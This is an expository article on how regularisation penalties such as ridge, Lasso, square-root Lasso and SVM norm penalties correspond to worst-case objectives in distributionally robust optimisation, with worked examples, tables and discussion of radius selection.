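# Regularisation as robustness: Lipschitz, variance and Hilbert-norm penalties as worst-case objectives

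## Background: penalties, worst-case risk and what an equivalence means

Regularisation adds to the training objective a term that grows with the size or sensitivity of the model, so that the fitted model follows the sample less closely. The usual justification is that simple models generalise better. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model that minimises the largest expected loss over a set of probability distributions. Its justification is that the set specifies in advance which changes in the data the model should withstand. For many common penalties, the two methods lead to the same or nearly the same optimisation problem, so the penalty can be interpreted as protection against those changes.

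In supervised learning the data are N examples zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), each a list of predictors x together with its outcome y, and the task is to choose parameters θ for a model that predicts y from x. A loss ℓ(θ, z) scores the error on a single example; Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, give the squared error of linear regression and the log-loss of logistic regression as standard cases. The quantity of interest is the true risk, the expected loss under the distribution P that generates the examples. Nobody knows P, so the usual substitute is the empirical risk, the average loss over the sample:

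L̂(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ).

The average loss L̂(θ) is the expected loss under the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each of the N examples weight 1/N. A model that minimises it tends to do worse on fresh data than on the sample. This is called overfitting in machine learning, the optimizer's curse in decision analysis and error maximisation in finance (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). The standard remedy is to minimise L̂(θ) + λR(θ) instead, where R is a penalty, such as a norm of θ, and λ ≥ 0 sets its strength.

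### Measuring the sensitivity of a model

Many of the penalties with a worst-case interpretation measure how much a model's output can change when its input changes. If the input to a linear model with output θ·x is perturbed by δ, the output changes by θ·δ. The dual norm of θ is the largest such change over all perturbations of norm at most 1. For θ = (3, −4), the dual norm is 7 if each coordinate of the input can change by up to 1 (the ℓ∞ norm, whose dual is the ℓ1 norm), and 5 if the perturbation has Euclidean length at most 1 (the ℓ2 norm, which is its own dual).

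The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to nonlinear functions. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. The function x² has Lipschitz constant 10 on the interval from 0 to 5, but no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because its slope grows without limit. For a linear function, the Lipschitz constant is the dual norm of the coefficients.

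Kernel methods use another measure, the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A kernel k(x, x′) scores the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), for example, equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The kernel's RKHS consists of weighted sums f = Σⱼ aⱼ k(xⱼ, ·) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) added up over all pairs i, j, and a function counts as a kernel only if this total is never negative. The norm is large for functions that vary sharply on the kernel's scale. With the Gaussian kernel above, a function that equals 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2 has a norm of at least about 1.5. If the same drop occurs between 0 and 0.1, the norm is at least about 20.

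### The worst-case problem

DRO replaces the single distribution P̂ with an ambiguity set, usually a ball of radius ε around P̂, and solves

min over θ of { max over all Q with D(Q, P̂) ≤ ε of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] },

where D is some distance between distributions and E_Q is the expectation under Q. The literature describes this as a game. One player picks θ; an adversary, whom Kuhn and colleagues call nature, sees that choice and answers with the distribution in the ball that makes its loss largest. No real opponent need exist. The adversary is a way of talking about the inner maximum.

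A related method, robust optimisation, takes the worst single value of the data within a set and uses no probabilities, which can make it very cautious. DRO instead takes the worst expectation over a set of distributions. It is usually traced to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand, and for decades most ambiguity sets likewise contained every distribution with certain moments. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so such a set stays wide however much data arrives. A ball around the empirical distribution avoids this because its radius can shrink to zero as the sample grows.

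Every DRO problem can be written as a penalised problem. The penalty is the worst-case risk minus the empirical risk, which Kuhn and colleagues call the DRO regularizer. It generally depends on the data as well as on θ, whereas the classical penalties depend on θ alone. An equivalence theorem is interesting when it shows that the regularizer has a familiar form, such as the radius times a norm of θ.

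### What the adversary may do

The form depends on the distance D, and the distances differ in what they let the adversary change.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan specifies how much mass goes from each point to each other point. The type-p distance is the p-th root of the average of (distance moved)^p, under the plan that turns P̂ into Q with the smallest such average. The adversary can therefore move examples to new points, subject to a limit on average movement. As p grows, the longest moves dominate the average. In the limit, type ∞, only the longest move counts, so the adversary may move every example by up to ε.

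A φ-divergence compares probabilities and ignores distance. If Q gives the i-th example the weight qᵢ in place of 1/N, the divergence is (1/N) Σᵢ φ(Nqᵢ), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Setting φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, and φ(s) = s log s gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Both are infinite if Q puts any weight on a value outside the sample. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, therefore describe this adversary as reweighting the examples, giving more weight to those with high loss and less to the rest.

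The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is the RKHS norm of the difference between their kernel averages. The kernel average of a distribution Q is the function whose value at x is the expected kernel similarity between x and a draw from Q. Equivalently, the MMD between Q and P̂ is the largest gap between E_Q[f] and E_P̂[f] over functions f of RKHS norm at most 1. The type-1 Wasserstein distance has the same form, but with f ranging over functions of Lipschitz constant at most 1. An adversary with an MMD budget may move mass, reweight it or add it anywhere, as long as the kernel average changes by no more than the budget in RKHS norm.

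A sample of three points at 0, 1 and 2, each with weight 1/3, illustrates the contrast. The loss of each point is its value, so the empirical risk is 1. The table gives the size of three changes under each distance, using the Gaussian kernel from above for the MMD.

| Change to the sample | New expected loss | Type-1 Wasserstein | χ² | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the point at 2 to 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | infinite | 0.10 |
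| Transfer weight 0.1 from the point at 0 to the point at 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Take weight 0.05 from the point at 0 and put it at 50 | 3.5 | 2.5 | infinite | 0.07 |

No χ² ball, however large its radius, contains the small nudge in the top row, though most people would think it the most harmless of the three changes. The MMD is smallest for the most extreme change, because a Gaussian kernel hardly distinguishes a point 50 units away from one 500 units away. Over an MMD ball with this kernel, the worst case of a loss that grows without limit is infinite, and results about such balls need a loss that lies in the kernel's RKHS, or is at least bounded by a function that does. The columns use different units, so a radius of 0.1 can't be interpreted without knowing the distance. Each distance also leads to its own penalty: norms and Lipschitz constants for Wasserstein balls, the variance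 of the loss for φ-divergences, and the RKHS norm for the MMD.

### Grades of correspondence

Authors use "equivalent" loosely for matches of quite different strength. The same three points are enough to tell them apart.

With the loss z and a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ε, the worst-case risk is 1 + ε. The adversary can reach this value by shifting every point right by ε, and no distribution in the ball has a higher risk, because the loss rises by one unit per unit of distance. This is an *exact identity*, meaning that worst-case risk equals penalised risk for every model and every radius that the theorem covers.

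If the loss is now capped at 2, the expression 1 + ε still bounds the worst case, but at ε = 3 it gives 4, while no distribution can push the capped loss above 2. The penalised risk is then an *upper bound*, meaning that it is at least the worst-case risk and may be much larger. When it is larger, the penalty is more cautious than the worst case requires.

The next example uses the loss z² and a type-2 ball. The empirical risk is 5/3 and the worst-case risk is (√(5/3) + ε)² = 5/3 + 2√(5/3)·ε + ε². Dropping the last term leaves a penalised risk that is linear in ε. At ε = 0.1 the penalised risk is 1.92 and the worst-case risk is 1.93. At ε = 1 they are 4.25 and 5.25. This is a *small-radius approximation*, meaning that the two objectives agree up to terms that vanish faster than the radius. It is unsafe here because it underestimates the worst-case risk.

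Finally, two problems may have the *same minimiser* but different objectives. If the worst-case risk is the square of some positive penalised quantity, minimising either one selects the same model, but a penalised value of 3 corresponds to a worst case of 9. In other cases the value of λ that matches a given radius ε depends on the data, so someone who has tuned λ by cross-validation needs a further calculation to find ε.

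Only an exact identity or an upper bound guarantees that the expected loss will not exceed the penalised risk for any distribution in the ball. A small-radius approximation shows what kind of change a penalty guards against, which is often what one wants to know, but it does not bound the loss at a radius of practical size. Adding a proven bound on the neglected terms to the penalty turns the approximation into an upper bound. A shared minimiser means that the chosen model is the robust one for some ball, but its worst-case loss has to be computed separately.

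### Three things called robustness

Even a perfect guarantee covers only the distributions in its ball, and people who call a model robust have different distributions in mind.

One concern is sampling error. The model will face the same distribution P that produced the sample, but P̂ only approximates it. Here the radius should shrink as N grows. Blanchet and colleagues note that when it shrinks at the usual rate, the DRO estimate of θ has the same asymptotic variance as the plain empirical minimiser, but also a bias of order 1/√N that the minimiser lacks. In large samples of fixed dimension, the robust estimate therefore has the larger mean squared error. They reply that model complexity and fairness between groups also matter, not only how mean squared error depends on sample size.

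A shift between training and deployment is a different problem, because more data from the training distribution will not remove it. For example, a hospital may train a model on last year's patients and use it on next year's. Choosing the radius then requires a judgement about how far the distribution may shift. Blanchet and colleagues say that this choice, like the choice of distance, depends partly on the decision maker's attitude to risk.

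The remaining sense concerns adversarial attacks, which are small changes to individual inputs designed to make a model err. Type ∞ fits this case because it limits how far each example can move. A type-1 ball of the same radius contains the type-∞ ball, so it covers these attacks too, but it also covers many other changes. For instance, it lets a single example move by Nε if the others stay fixed, which is a distance of 10 for a thousand examples and ε = 0.01. Either ball, centred on P̂, describes attacks on the training examples. The radius must also allow for sampling error if the ball is to cover attacks on new inputs.

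Robustness can also mean resistance to outliers already in the training data, though the sources disagree about whether that sense belongs here. Chen and Paschalidis motivate DRO with a regression line that a few outliers have pulled away from the other points, and they describe an adversary who may affect the training set. Blanchet and colleagues assign that problem to classical robust statistics, where the error comes before the decision. The statistician can then try to undo the error by looking for the most favourable distribution near the sample, which means minimising over distributions where DRO maximises. Their distinction is clearly right for φ-divergence balls, because an adversary who raises the weight of high-loss examples gives an outlier more influence. With a Wasserstein ball, the effect also depends on the loss.

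### From a ball that contains the truth to a bound on the true risk

Suppose the radius is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the sample, the ball contains P. Whenever it does, P is one of the distributions over which the adversary maximises, and a maximum is at least as large as any of the values it ranges over. Hence

E_P[ℓ(θ, z)] ≤ max over all Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)].

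The inequality holds for all θ simultaneously, including one chosen after looking at the data. It requires no condition on the number of parameters or the richness of the model class. If the penalised risk equals the worst-case risk or is an upper bound on it, it is also an upper bound on the true risk, with the same probability. The argument also works under distribution shift, with the deployment distribution in place of P. The Wasserstein distance and the MMD obey the triangle inequality, so for them the radius can be the sum of an allowance for sampling error and an allowance for the shift.

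The difficulty now lies in choosing a radius large enough for the ball to contain P. When P is continuous, no χ² or KL ball around P̂ contains it, because these balls hold only reweightings of the observed examples. Confidence bounds from these balls therefore need other statistical arguments. Wasserstein balls can contain a continuous P, but the radius they need shrinks more slowly with N as the dimension d of the data grows. Kuhn and colleagues report that for distributions with light tails and d above 2, the necessary radius shrinks like N^(−1/d), and that this rate is essentially the best possible. Halving the radius therefore takes 2^d times as much data, a factor of 1,024 in ten dimensions. For linear prediction models, the problem reduces to one dimension, along the direction of θ, and the rate improves to 1/√N.

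Blanchet and colleagues describe another way to avoid the very large balls. They require only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best-fitting θ as P, rather than P itself. This can permit a much smaller radius and yields a confidence region for θ. It does not yield the inequality above, since P may lie outside the ball.

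## Linear regression: norm penalties as protection against perturbed features

The first exact results were for linear regression on a fixed table of data, rather than for distributions. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) minimised the worst-case residual of least-squares problems whose data are unknown but bounded. The features of the N examples form the rows of a matrix X with d columns, and the outcomes form a vector y. A linear model with coefficients θ leaves the residuals r = y − Xθ, and least squares minimises their Euclidean length ‖r‖₂. In the robust problem, an adversary who has seen θ replaces X by X + Δ, where Δ can be any matrix whose Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most ρ.

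The residuals become r − Δθ. By the triangle inequality their length is at most ‖r‖₂ + ‖Δθ‖₂, and ‖Δθ‖₂ is at most ρ‖θ‖₂. The adversary can reach this bound by shifting the features of example i by

−ρ · (rᵢ/‖r‖₂) · (θ/‖θ‖₂).

The shift runs along the coefficient vector and is proportional to the example's residual, so that every residual grows by the same factor. (If all residuals are zero, any unit vector can stand in for r/‖r‖₂.) Hence

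max over ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ρ of ‖y − (X + Δ)θ‖₂ = ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖θ‖₂.

This is an exact identity. For two examples with residuals 3 and 4, coefficients θ = (3, −4) and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5. The adversary moves the first example by 0.06 and the second by 0.08. The residuals become 3.3 and 4.4, and their vector has length 5.5.

The proof uses only the fact that Δ stretches θ by a factor of at most ρ. The worst case therefore stays the same if the adversary may choose any Δ with that property, however large its Frobenius norm. El Ghaoui and Lebret also allow errors in the outcomes. If we append y to X as an extra column and apply the same argument to (−θ, 1), the penalty becomes ρ√(‖θ‖₂² + 1).

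*Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues, 1997) posed a similar problem in the same year and contrasted it with total least squares, an older method for data with errors in the features. Total least squares also looks for a perturbation Δ, but it picks the one that gives the best fit and sets no bound in advance on its size.

### Why this is not quite ridge regression

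Ridge regression, also called Tikhonov regularisation, minimises ‖r‖₂² + λ‖θ‖₂². Both terms carry a square, and in the robust problem neither does. The two problems still select the same model if λ has the right value. At the ridge solution Xᵀr = λθ. At the robust solution, provided that r and θ are not zero, Xᵀr = ρ(‖r‖₂/‖θ‖₂)θ. The conditions agree when

λ = ρ‖r‖₂/‖θ‖₂,

with r and θ taken from the fitted model. In the terms of the background section, the problems have the same minimiser at a data-dependent λ. Someone who uses one value of λ on two data sets is protecting against perturbations of two different sizes, and the noisier data set, with its larger residuals, gets the smaller radius. The extremes differ too. Once ρ reaches ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₂ the robust problem sets every coefficient to exactly zero, whereas ridge regression only approaches zero as λ grows without limit.

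The ridge objective does yield a guarantee, after a correction. For any λ > 0,

(‖r‖₂ + ρ‖θ‖₂)² ≤ (1 + ρ²/λ)(‖r‖₂² + λ‖θ‖₂²),

so a ridge fit bounds the worst-case sum of squares at every radius, and the bound is tight when λ and ρ match as above. In the example, λ = 0.1 gives 1.1 × 27.5 = 30.25, which is 5.5². Without the factor in front, the ridge objective of 27.5 falls short of the worst case.

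The squared form also corresponds to random noise. Suppose each feature is perturbed by noise with mean zero and standard deviation s, independent of everything else. The cross term between the noise and the residual then averages to zero, and the expected squared error of an example rises by exactly s²‖θ‖₂². Ridge regression with λ = Ns² therefore minimises the expected sum of squares under random noise. The unsquared penalty corresponds to noise that lines up with the residuals, which only an adversary who knows the outcomes could arrange.

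### One budget per feature: the Lasso

The Frobenius limit lets the adversary spend the whole budget wherever it hurts most, and the optimal choice gives column j a share proportional to |θⱼ|. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave each feature a budget of its own. The j-th column δⱼ of Δ may have Euclidean length up to cⱼ, and the columns face no joint limit. Since Δθ is the sum of the θⱼδⱼ, its length is at most Σⱼ cⱼ|θⱼ|. The adversary reaches this value by pointing every column along the residuals, δⱼ = −cⱼ sign(θⱼ) r/‖r‖₂, so that all the contributions add up. The worst-case residual norm is then

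‖r‖₂ + Σⱼ cⱼ|θⱼ|.

With equal budgets c, the penalty is c‖θ‖₁. The Lasso, a form of regression popular because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero, uses the same penalty. The usual Lasso squares the residual norm, so again the two objectives differ, but they have the same minimiser when the Lasso's penalty weight is 2c‖r‖₂. With the residuals and coefficients of the example above and c = 0.1, the worst case is 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.7.

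Allowing for perturbed features also explains why some coefficients are exactly zero. At the solution, the coefficient of feature j must be zero if |xⱼ·r|/‖r‖₂ is less than cⱼ, where xⱼ is the j-th column of X and r is the residual vector of the fitted model. That quantity is the length of the smallest change to xⱼ that would make it orthogonal to r. So a feature drops out when an allowed perturbation could remove its remaining connection with the outcome. Xu and colleagues say that, essentially, a coefficient is nonzero if its feature stays relevant under every allowed perturbation. They also point out that the earlier robust formulations, which limited the Frobenius norm of the perturbation or treated each row separately, do not produce sparse solutions.

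Separate budgets suit data in which each feature comes from its own noisy pre-processing step with a known error. A feature from a precise instrument can then have a smaller cⱼ than one from a questionnaire, which gives a Lasso with a different weight for each coefficient. If the analyst knows the distribution of the errors, they can use simulation to find a cⱼ that the error in feature j will exceed only with a chosen small probability. If the analyst knows only the mean and covariance of the errors, Xu and colleagues bound that probability with a generalised Markov inequality. The theorem now appears in textbooks, including *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

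The Lasso protects a given θ against bounded errors in the features, but it does not guarantee that a slightly different sample would have led to a similar θ. When two features carry nearly the same information, for instance, a few examples can determine which of them the Lasso keeps. Xu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that encourages sparsity cannot be stable, where stability means, roughly, that removing one training example hardly changes the loss of the fitted model.

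### Where robustification and regularisation part

Frobenius and column budgets are two cases of a general construction. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, start from any norm g for the residuals and any norm h for the penalty. The adversary may choose any Δ with g(Δθ) ≤ λh(θ) for all θ. The worst-case residual norm is then g(r) + λh(θ). As before, the triangle inequality gives this as an upper bound, and a perturbation aligned with the residuals attains it.

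So every norm penalty has a robust interpretation when the loss is a norm, and the existence of one therefore means little. The penalty itself defines the set of perturbations, so the ℓ1 norm in the Lasso may be only an artefact of a set chosen to produce it. Bertsimas and Copenhaver raise this objection and answer that the column-budget set can also be described without the ℓ1 norm, as exactly the matrices Δ for which ‖Δθ‖₂ is at most λ times the number of nonzero coefficients of θ, for all θ of norm at most 1. This description ties the set directly to sparsity. Whether errors in real data look like this is a separate question, for which the plain description, an error of bounded total size in each column, is more useful.

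The difficulty comes when the analyst starts from a plausible set and asks for the penalty. Suppose each entry of X may be off by up to c, which is how one would describe rounding. For least squares, the adversary can now add c‖θ‖₁ to the absolute value of every residual separately, and the worst case is

√( Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + c‖θ‖₁)² ).

In general, this worst case does not equal the residual norm plus a multiple of a norm of θ. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that it lies between ‖r‖₂ + c‖θ‖₁ and ‖r‖₂ + √N·c‖θ‖₁, and that neither bound can be improved. With N = 100, ‖r‖₂ = 10 and c‖θ‖₁ = 0.1, the bounds are 10.1 and 11. If all residuals have size 1, the worst case is 11. If one residual is 10 and the rest are zero, it is about 10.15. The penalty needed to match the worst case therefore depends on how evenly the errors are spread over the examples, and the gap between the bounds widens as N grows.

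The table lists the main cases for an adversary with a budget c.

| Loss | What the adversary may change | Penalty | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of the sum of squares | All of X, Frobenius norm up to c | c‖θ‖₂ | Exact identity |
| Root of the sum of squares | Each column, length up to c | c‖θ‖₁ | Exact identity |
| Root of the sum of squares | Each entry, by up to c | √N·c‖θ‖₁ | Upper bound |
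| Sum of absolute errors | Each entry, by up to c | N·c‖θ‖₁ | Exact identity |
| Largest absolute error | Each entry, by up to c | c‖θ‖₁ | Exact identity |

Absolute errors restore the identity because each residual contributes its increase in full, whatever its size.

When the robust and penalised problems are not equivalent, the upper bound still holds, but tuning λ may not recover the robust model. Bertsimas and Copenhaver construct examples in which the robust solution does not solve the penalised problem for any value of λ, and the penalised solution does not solve the robust problem at any radius.

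Budgets can also be combined. The elastic net, which penalises λ‖θ‖₁ + μ‖θ‖₂, answers an adversary who adds a perturbation with bounded columns to one with a bounded Frobenius norm. (Bertsimas and Copenhaver print an entry-by-entry limit for the first of these, but their own result on least squares rules that version out.)

### From matrices to distributions: the square-root Lasso

A limit on Δ refers to the particular N examples in the table, and no rule follows from it for how large the limit should be as N changes. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, moved the problem to distributions, where such a rule exists. Their adversary picks any distribution Q within type-2 Wasserstein distance ε of the empirical distribution. It may move the features of an example but not its outcome, since changing an outcome has infinite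 cost. Write ‖·‖ for the norm that measures how far the features move, ‖·‖* for its dual, and MSE(θ) for the mean squared error on the sample. Then

max over Q of E_Q[(y − θ·x)²] = ( √MSE(θ) + ε‖θ‖* )².

The proof has the same shape as the one for matrices. Take a transport plan that carries the sample to Q, and let x′ be the place to which x moves. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, the root mean squared error under Q is at most √MSE(θ) plus the root mean square of θ·(x′ − x). Since |θ·(x′ − x)| ≤ ‖θ‖*‖x′ − x‖, and the root mean square distance moved is at most ε, the second part is at most ε‖θ‖*. To reach the bound, the adversary moves example i a distance of

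ε|rᵢ|/√MSE(θ)

in the direction that enlarges its residual fastest.

Blanchet and colleagues themselves argue by duality, a method that carries over to other losses. They replace the limit on movement with a penalty of γ per unit of squared distance. For an example with residual rᵢ, the largest possible value of the squared error minus the penalty is rᵢ²γ/(γ − ‖θ‖*²) if γ exceeds ‖θ‖*². Otherwise it is infinite, because the squared error grows faster than the penalty as the example moves. The worst case is the smallest value, over all γ > ‖θ‖*², of γε² plus the average of these maxima across the examples, which gives the formula above.

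Suppose the root mean squared error is 1, ‖θ‖* = 2 and ε = 0.1. The worst-case mean squared error is then (1 + 0.2)² = 1.44. The worst-case perturbation moves the feature vector of an example with residual 1 by 0.1 and that of an example with residual 3 by 0.3, and it does not move an example that the model fits perfectly, so every residual grows by 20 per cent. Random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each feature, with ‖θ‖₂ = 2, would raise the mean squared error only to 1.04.

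The robust model therefore also minimises √MSE(θ) + ε‖θ‖*, and the square of this quantity exactly equals the robust objective. If the adversary's perturbation is measured by the largest change in any single feature (the ℓ∞ norm), the dual norm is ℓ1 and the result is the square-root Lasso, which statisticians had already proposed for other reasons. Its penalty weight λ equals the radius ε, whatever the data.

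Rescaling recovers the older results. If N examples move by a root mean square distance of ε, the perturbation matrix Δ has Frobenius norm ε√N, so El Ghaoui and Lebret's ρ equals ε√N when both results use Euclidean distance. In the ℓ1 case, the worst-case perturbation is the one in the theorem of Xu and colleagues, with c = ε√N. An adversary who picks a distribution has more freedom, such as splitting an example and moving its parts to different places, but for squared error this freedom does not increase the worst-case loss. If the outcomes may also move, the penalty is ε times the dual norm of (−θ, 1). When the dual norm is ℓ1, the penalty is ε‖θ‖₁ + ε, and the constant ε does not change the selected model.

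This formula also shows how a Wasserstein ball treats outliers under squared error, which matters because Chen and Paschalidis gave outliers as a motive for DRO. The adversary pushes an outlier further than any other example, but it magnifies all residuals by the same factor, so an outlier has the same influence relative to the other examples as in ordinary least squares. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, which flattens the fitted line whether or not an outlier has tilted it. Bertsimas and Copenhaver observe that robust optimisation generally keeps the loss and adds a penalty, while robust statistics changes the loss, for instance to absolute error, which usually handles errors in the outcomes better.

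### Setting the radius

Because of the identity, choosing λ amounts to choosing ε. As the background section reported, the radius a ball needs to contain the true distribution P generally shrinks only like N^(−1/d). With 300 features and 10,000 examples, N^(−1/d) is 0.97, compared with 1 for a single example. A λ of this size would wipe out most real effects.

Blanchet and colleagues use the weaker requirement from the background section, that some distribution Q in the ball has the true coefficients θ₀ as its best fit. This is the case if the residuals of θ₀ are uncorrelated with the features in the sense that

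E_Q[(y − θ₀·x)x] = 0,

which is a set of d equations. The profile function, which gives the method its name, assigns to θ₀ the smallest transport cost from the sample to any distribution that satisfies these equations. In the units used here the cost is a squared distance. The right ε² is the value that this cost stays below with probability 1 − α.

Estimating a mean shows why this needs only a radius of order N^(−1/2). Suppose the true mean is 5 and the sample average is 5.1. Shifting every observation down by 0.1 gives a distribution with mean 5, and no smaller perturbation does, so the necessary radius is 0.1. The gap between the sample average and the true mean is typically σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation. The perturbed distribution has to match only the true mean and can differ from the true distribution in every other way. In regression it has to match d numbers, and for fixed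 d the rate is the same.

The exact distribution of the cost for large N depends on the unknown θ₀, but Blanchet and colleagues bound it by a quantity that does not depend on θ₀. If the errors are normal with mean zero and independent of the features, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the confidence level 1 − α and the norm that measures movement (ℓ∞ for the square-root Lasso).
2. Estimate the second-moment matrix of the features, E[xxᵀ], from the sample.
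3. Draw many normal vectors Z with mean zero and this covariance matrix, and find the value that the norm of Z stays below in a fraction 1 − α of the draws.
4. Multiply that value by √(π/(π − 2)), about 1.66, and divide by √N. The result is both ε and λ.

The variance of the errors appears nowhere, which is the main practical advantage of the square-root Lasso over the ordinary one. For the square-root Lasso with features scaled to mean square 1, a simple formula replaces the simulation:

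λ = 1.66 · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √N,

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. (Blanchet and colleagues print the factor π/(π − 2), about 2.75, without the square root that their own theorem implies. The larger value is safe but more cautious than necessary.) At 95 per cent confidence and d = 300, λ is 0.33 for 350 examples and 0.062 for 10,000. In words, the model at 350 examples withstands a root mean square shift of a third of a standard deviation in all features at once. Doubling the number of features raises λ by less than 5 per cent, because the dependence on d is only of order √(log d). Earlier work on the square-root Lasso had arrived at a penalty of the same form from purely statistical considerations, which is some reassurance that the adversary is not asking for anything odd.

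The bound is loose when the signal is strong. In the Euclidean case, Blanchet and colleagues calculate that it can exceed the exact value by a factor that grows with ‖θ₀‖₂² relative to the error variance. They suggest substituting an estimate of θ₀ to get a smaller radius, but leave testing this to later work.

Their main experiment simulates an outcome that depends on three of 300 or 600 features, with coefficients 3, 2 and 1.5. The errors are normal with standard deviation 10, so no model can have an expected squared error below 100. The table gives the test error with 300 features, averaged over 100 repetitions.

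| Training examples | Square-root Lasso, λ from the profile method | Square-root Lasso, λ from cross-validation | Ordinary least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 122.6 | 117.3 | 702.7 |
| 700 | 118.0 | 115.5 | 178.4 |
| 3,500 | 108.4 | 113.8 | 114.8 |
| 10,000 | 106.0 | 112.8 | 107.7 |

Either penalty greatly improves the regression when N is barely above d. The profile method is slightly worse than cross-validation in small samples, but it needs only one fit instead of many. Its lead in large samples is somewhat suspect. Cross-validation does worse than least squares at 10,000 examples, which should not happen because a λ close to zero reproduces least squares. Perhaps the candidate values did not go low enough. The runs with 600 features are harder to use because several of the reported test errors are below 100, the lowest being 94.9. On a real data set of 442 diabetes patients with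 64 predictors, of whom 142 were used for training, the test errors were 0.60 for the profile method, 0.57 for cross-validation and 1.38 for least squares. Together, the results support the modest claim that the theoretical λ performs about as well as a tuned one.

Blanchet and colleagues also found that the worst-case loss exceeded 100, the error of the true coefficients, in 96 to 98 per cent of runs, against a target of 95 per cent. This loss is a bound on the best achievable error, and at this radius it does not automatically cover the fitted model's error, which is larger. *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (Blanchet, Murthy and Si, 2019) later studied confidence regions for the coefficients that such estimators target.

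A bound on the true error of the fitted model is nevertheless possible at a much better rate than N^(−1/d), because squared error depends on P only through its second moments. Let S be the second-moment matrix of the features and the outcome together, and Ŝ its counterpart in the sample. The true root mean squared error of θ is the length of S^(1/2)(−θ, 1), and the error on the sample is the length of Ŝ^(1/2)(−θ, 1). The two lengths differ by at most the largest singular value of S^(1/2) − Ŝ^(1/2), times √(‖θ‖₂² + 1). Whenever ε is at least that singular value,

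true root mean squared error ≤ √MSE(θ) + ε√(‖θ‖₂² + 1)

for all θ at once, at any sample size. The right-hand side is the penalised risk for an adversary who may move features and outcomes in Euclidean distance. For uncorrelated normal variables of unit variance the required ε is about √(d/N), or 0.17 with 300 features and 10,000 examples. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtained finite-sample bounds for a much wider class of losses, again with a radius of order N^(−1/2) and a remainder that shrinks faster.

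### Sampling error and deployment shift

All these prescriptions allow only for sampling error, so λ goes to zero as the sample grows. In El Ghaoui and Lebret's units, the profile radius ε√N does not depend on the sample size, and with 300 features it is about 6.2. The adversary's total perturbation is therefore limited to a fixed amount, which must be spread over more examples as the sample grows.

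Suppose a clinic will use the model with a new instrument, whose readings may differ from the old ones by a root mean square of 0.2 standard deviations. The profile λ exceeds 0.2 when there are fewer than about 975 examples, so a small study would have some protection by accident. With 10,000 examples, λ is 0.062, which is too small to cover the change, even though the readings may still differ by just as much. Cross-validation also misses the change, because it tests the model on held-out examples from the old instrument. To cover it, the radius must include a constant term of 0.2 that does not shrink as N grows.

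That fixed part shrinks the coefficient even with unlimited data. For a single feature with unit variance and a true coefficient of 3, setting ε = 0.2 makes the robust coefficient fall short of the true one by εσ/√(1 − ε²), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The shortfall is 0.2 when σ = 1. When σ = 10, as in the simulation above, it is 2.04, about two thirds of the true coefficient. It grows with σ because the adversary aims its shifts at the residuals, and large residuals make every shift more damaging. A new instrument whose errors are unrelated to the outcomes would do far less harm, and the squared ridge penalty is better calibrated to protect against such errors.

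## Logistic regression and other losses of bounded slope: the Lipschitz penalty

Squared error becomes steeper as the residual grows, which is why its worst case in the previous section involved a square. Many other losses, including those of support vector machines and logistic regression, have a bounded slope. Over a type-1 Wasserstein ball, their worst-case risk is the empirical risk plus a multiple of a norm of the coefficients.

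An early result of this kind concerns the support vector machine, a linear classifier for labels y = +1 or −1. Its margin on example i is mᵢ = yᵢ θ·xᵢ, which is positive if the score θ·xᵢ has the right sign. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − mᵢ) is zero for margins above 1 and rises by one unit for every unit by which the margin falls below 1. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a support vector machine with a norm penalty is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) writes the equivalence out. An adversary shifts the feature vector of each example by some δᵢ, and all the shifts draw on one budget, Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. Leaving out the intercept, which the shifts do not affect,

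min over θ of { max over δ of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ θ·(xᵢ + δᵢ)) } = min over θ of { Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖θ‖* }.

A shift of length t lowers a margin by at most t‖θ‖*. If the margin is below 1, the hinge loss rises by the same amount, so the adversary gains c‖θ‖* whichever of these examples it attacks. This result depends on the examples sharing one budget. With separate budgets, the adversary would gain nothing from examples with very large margins, and the total increase would depend on how many examples have margins near or below 1.

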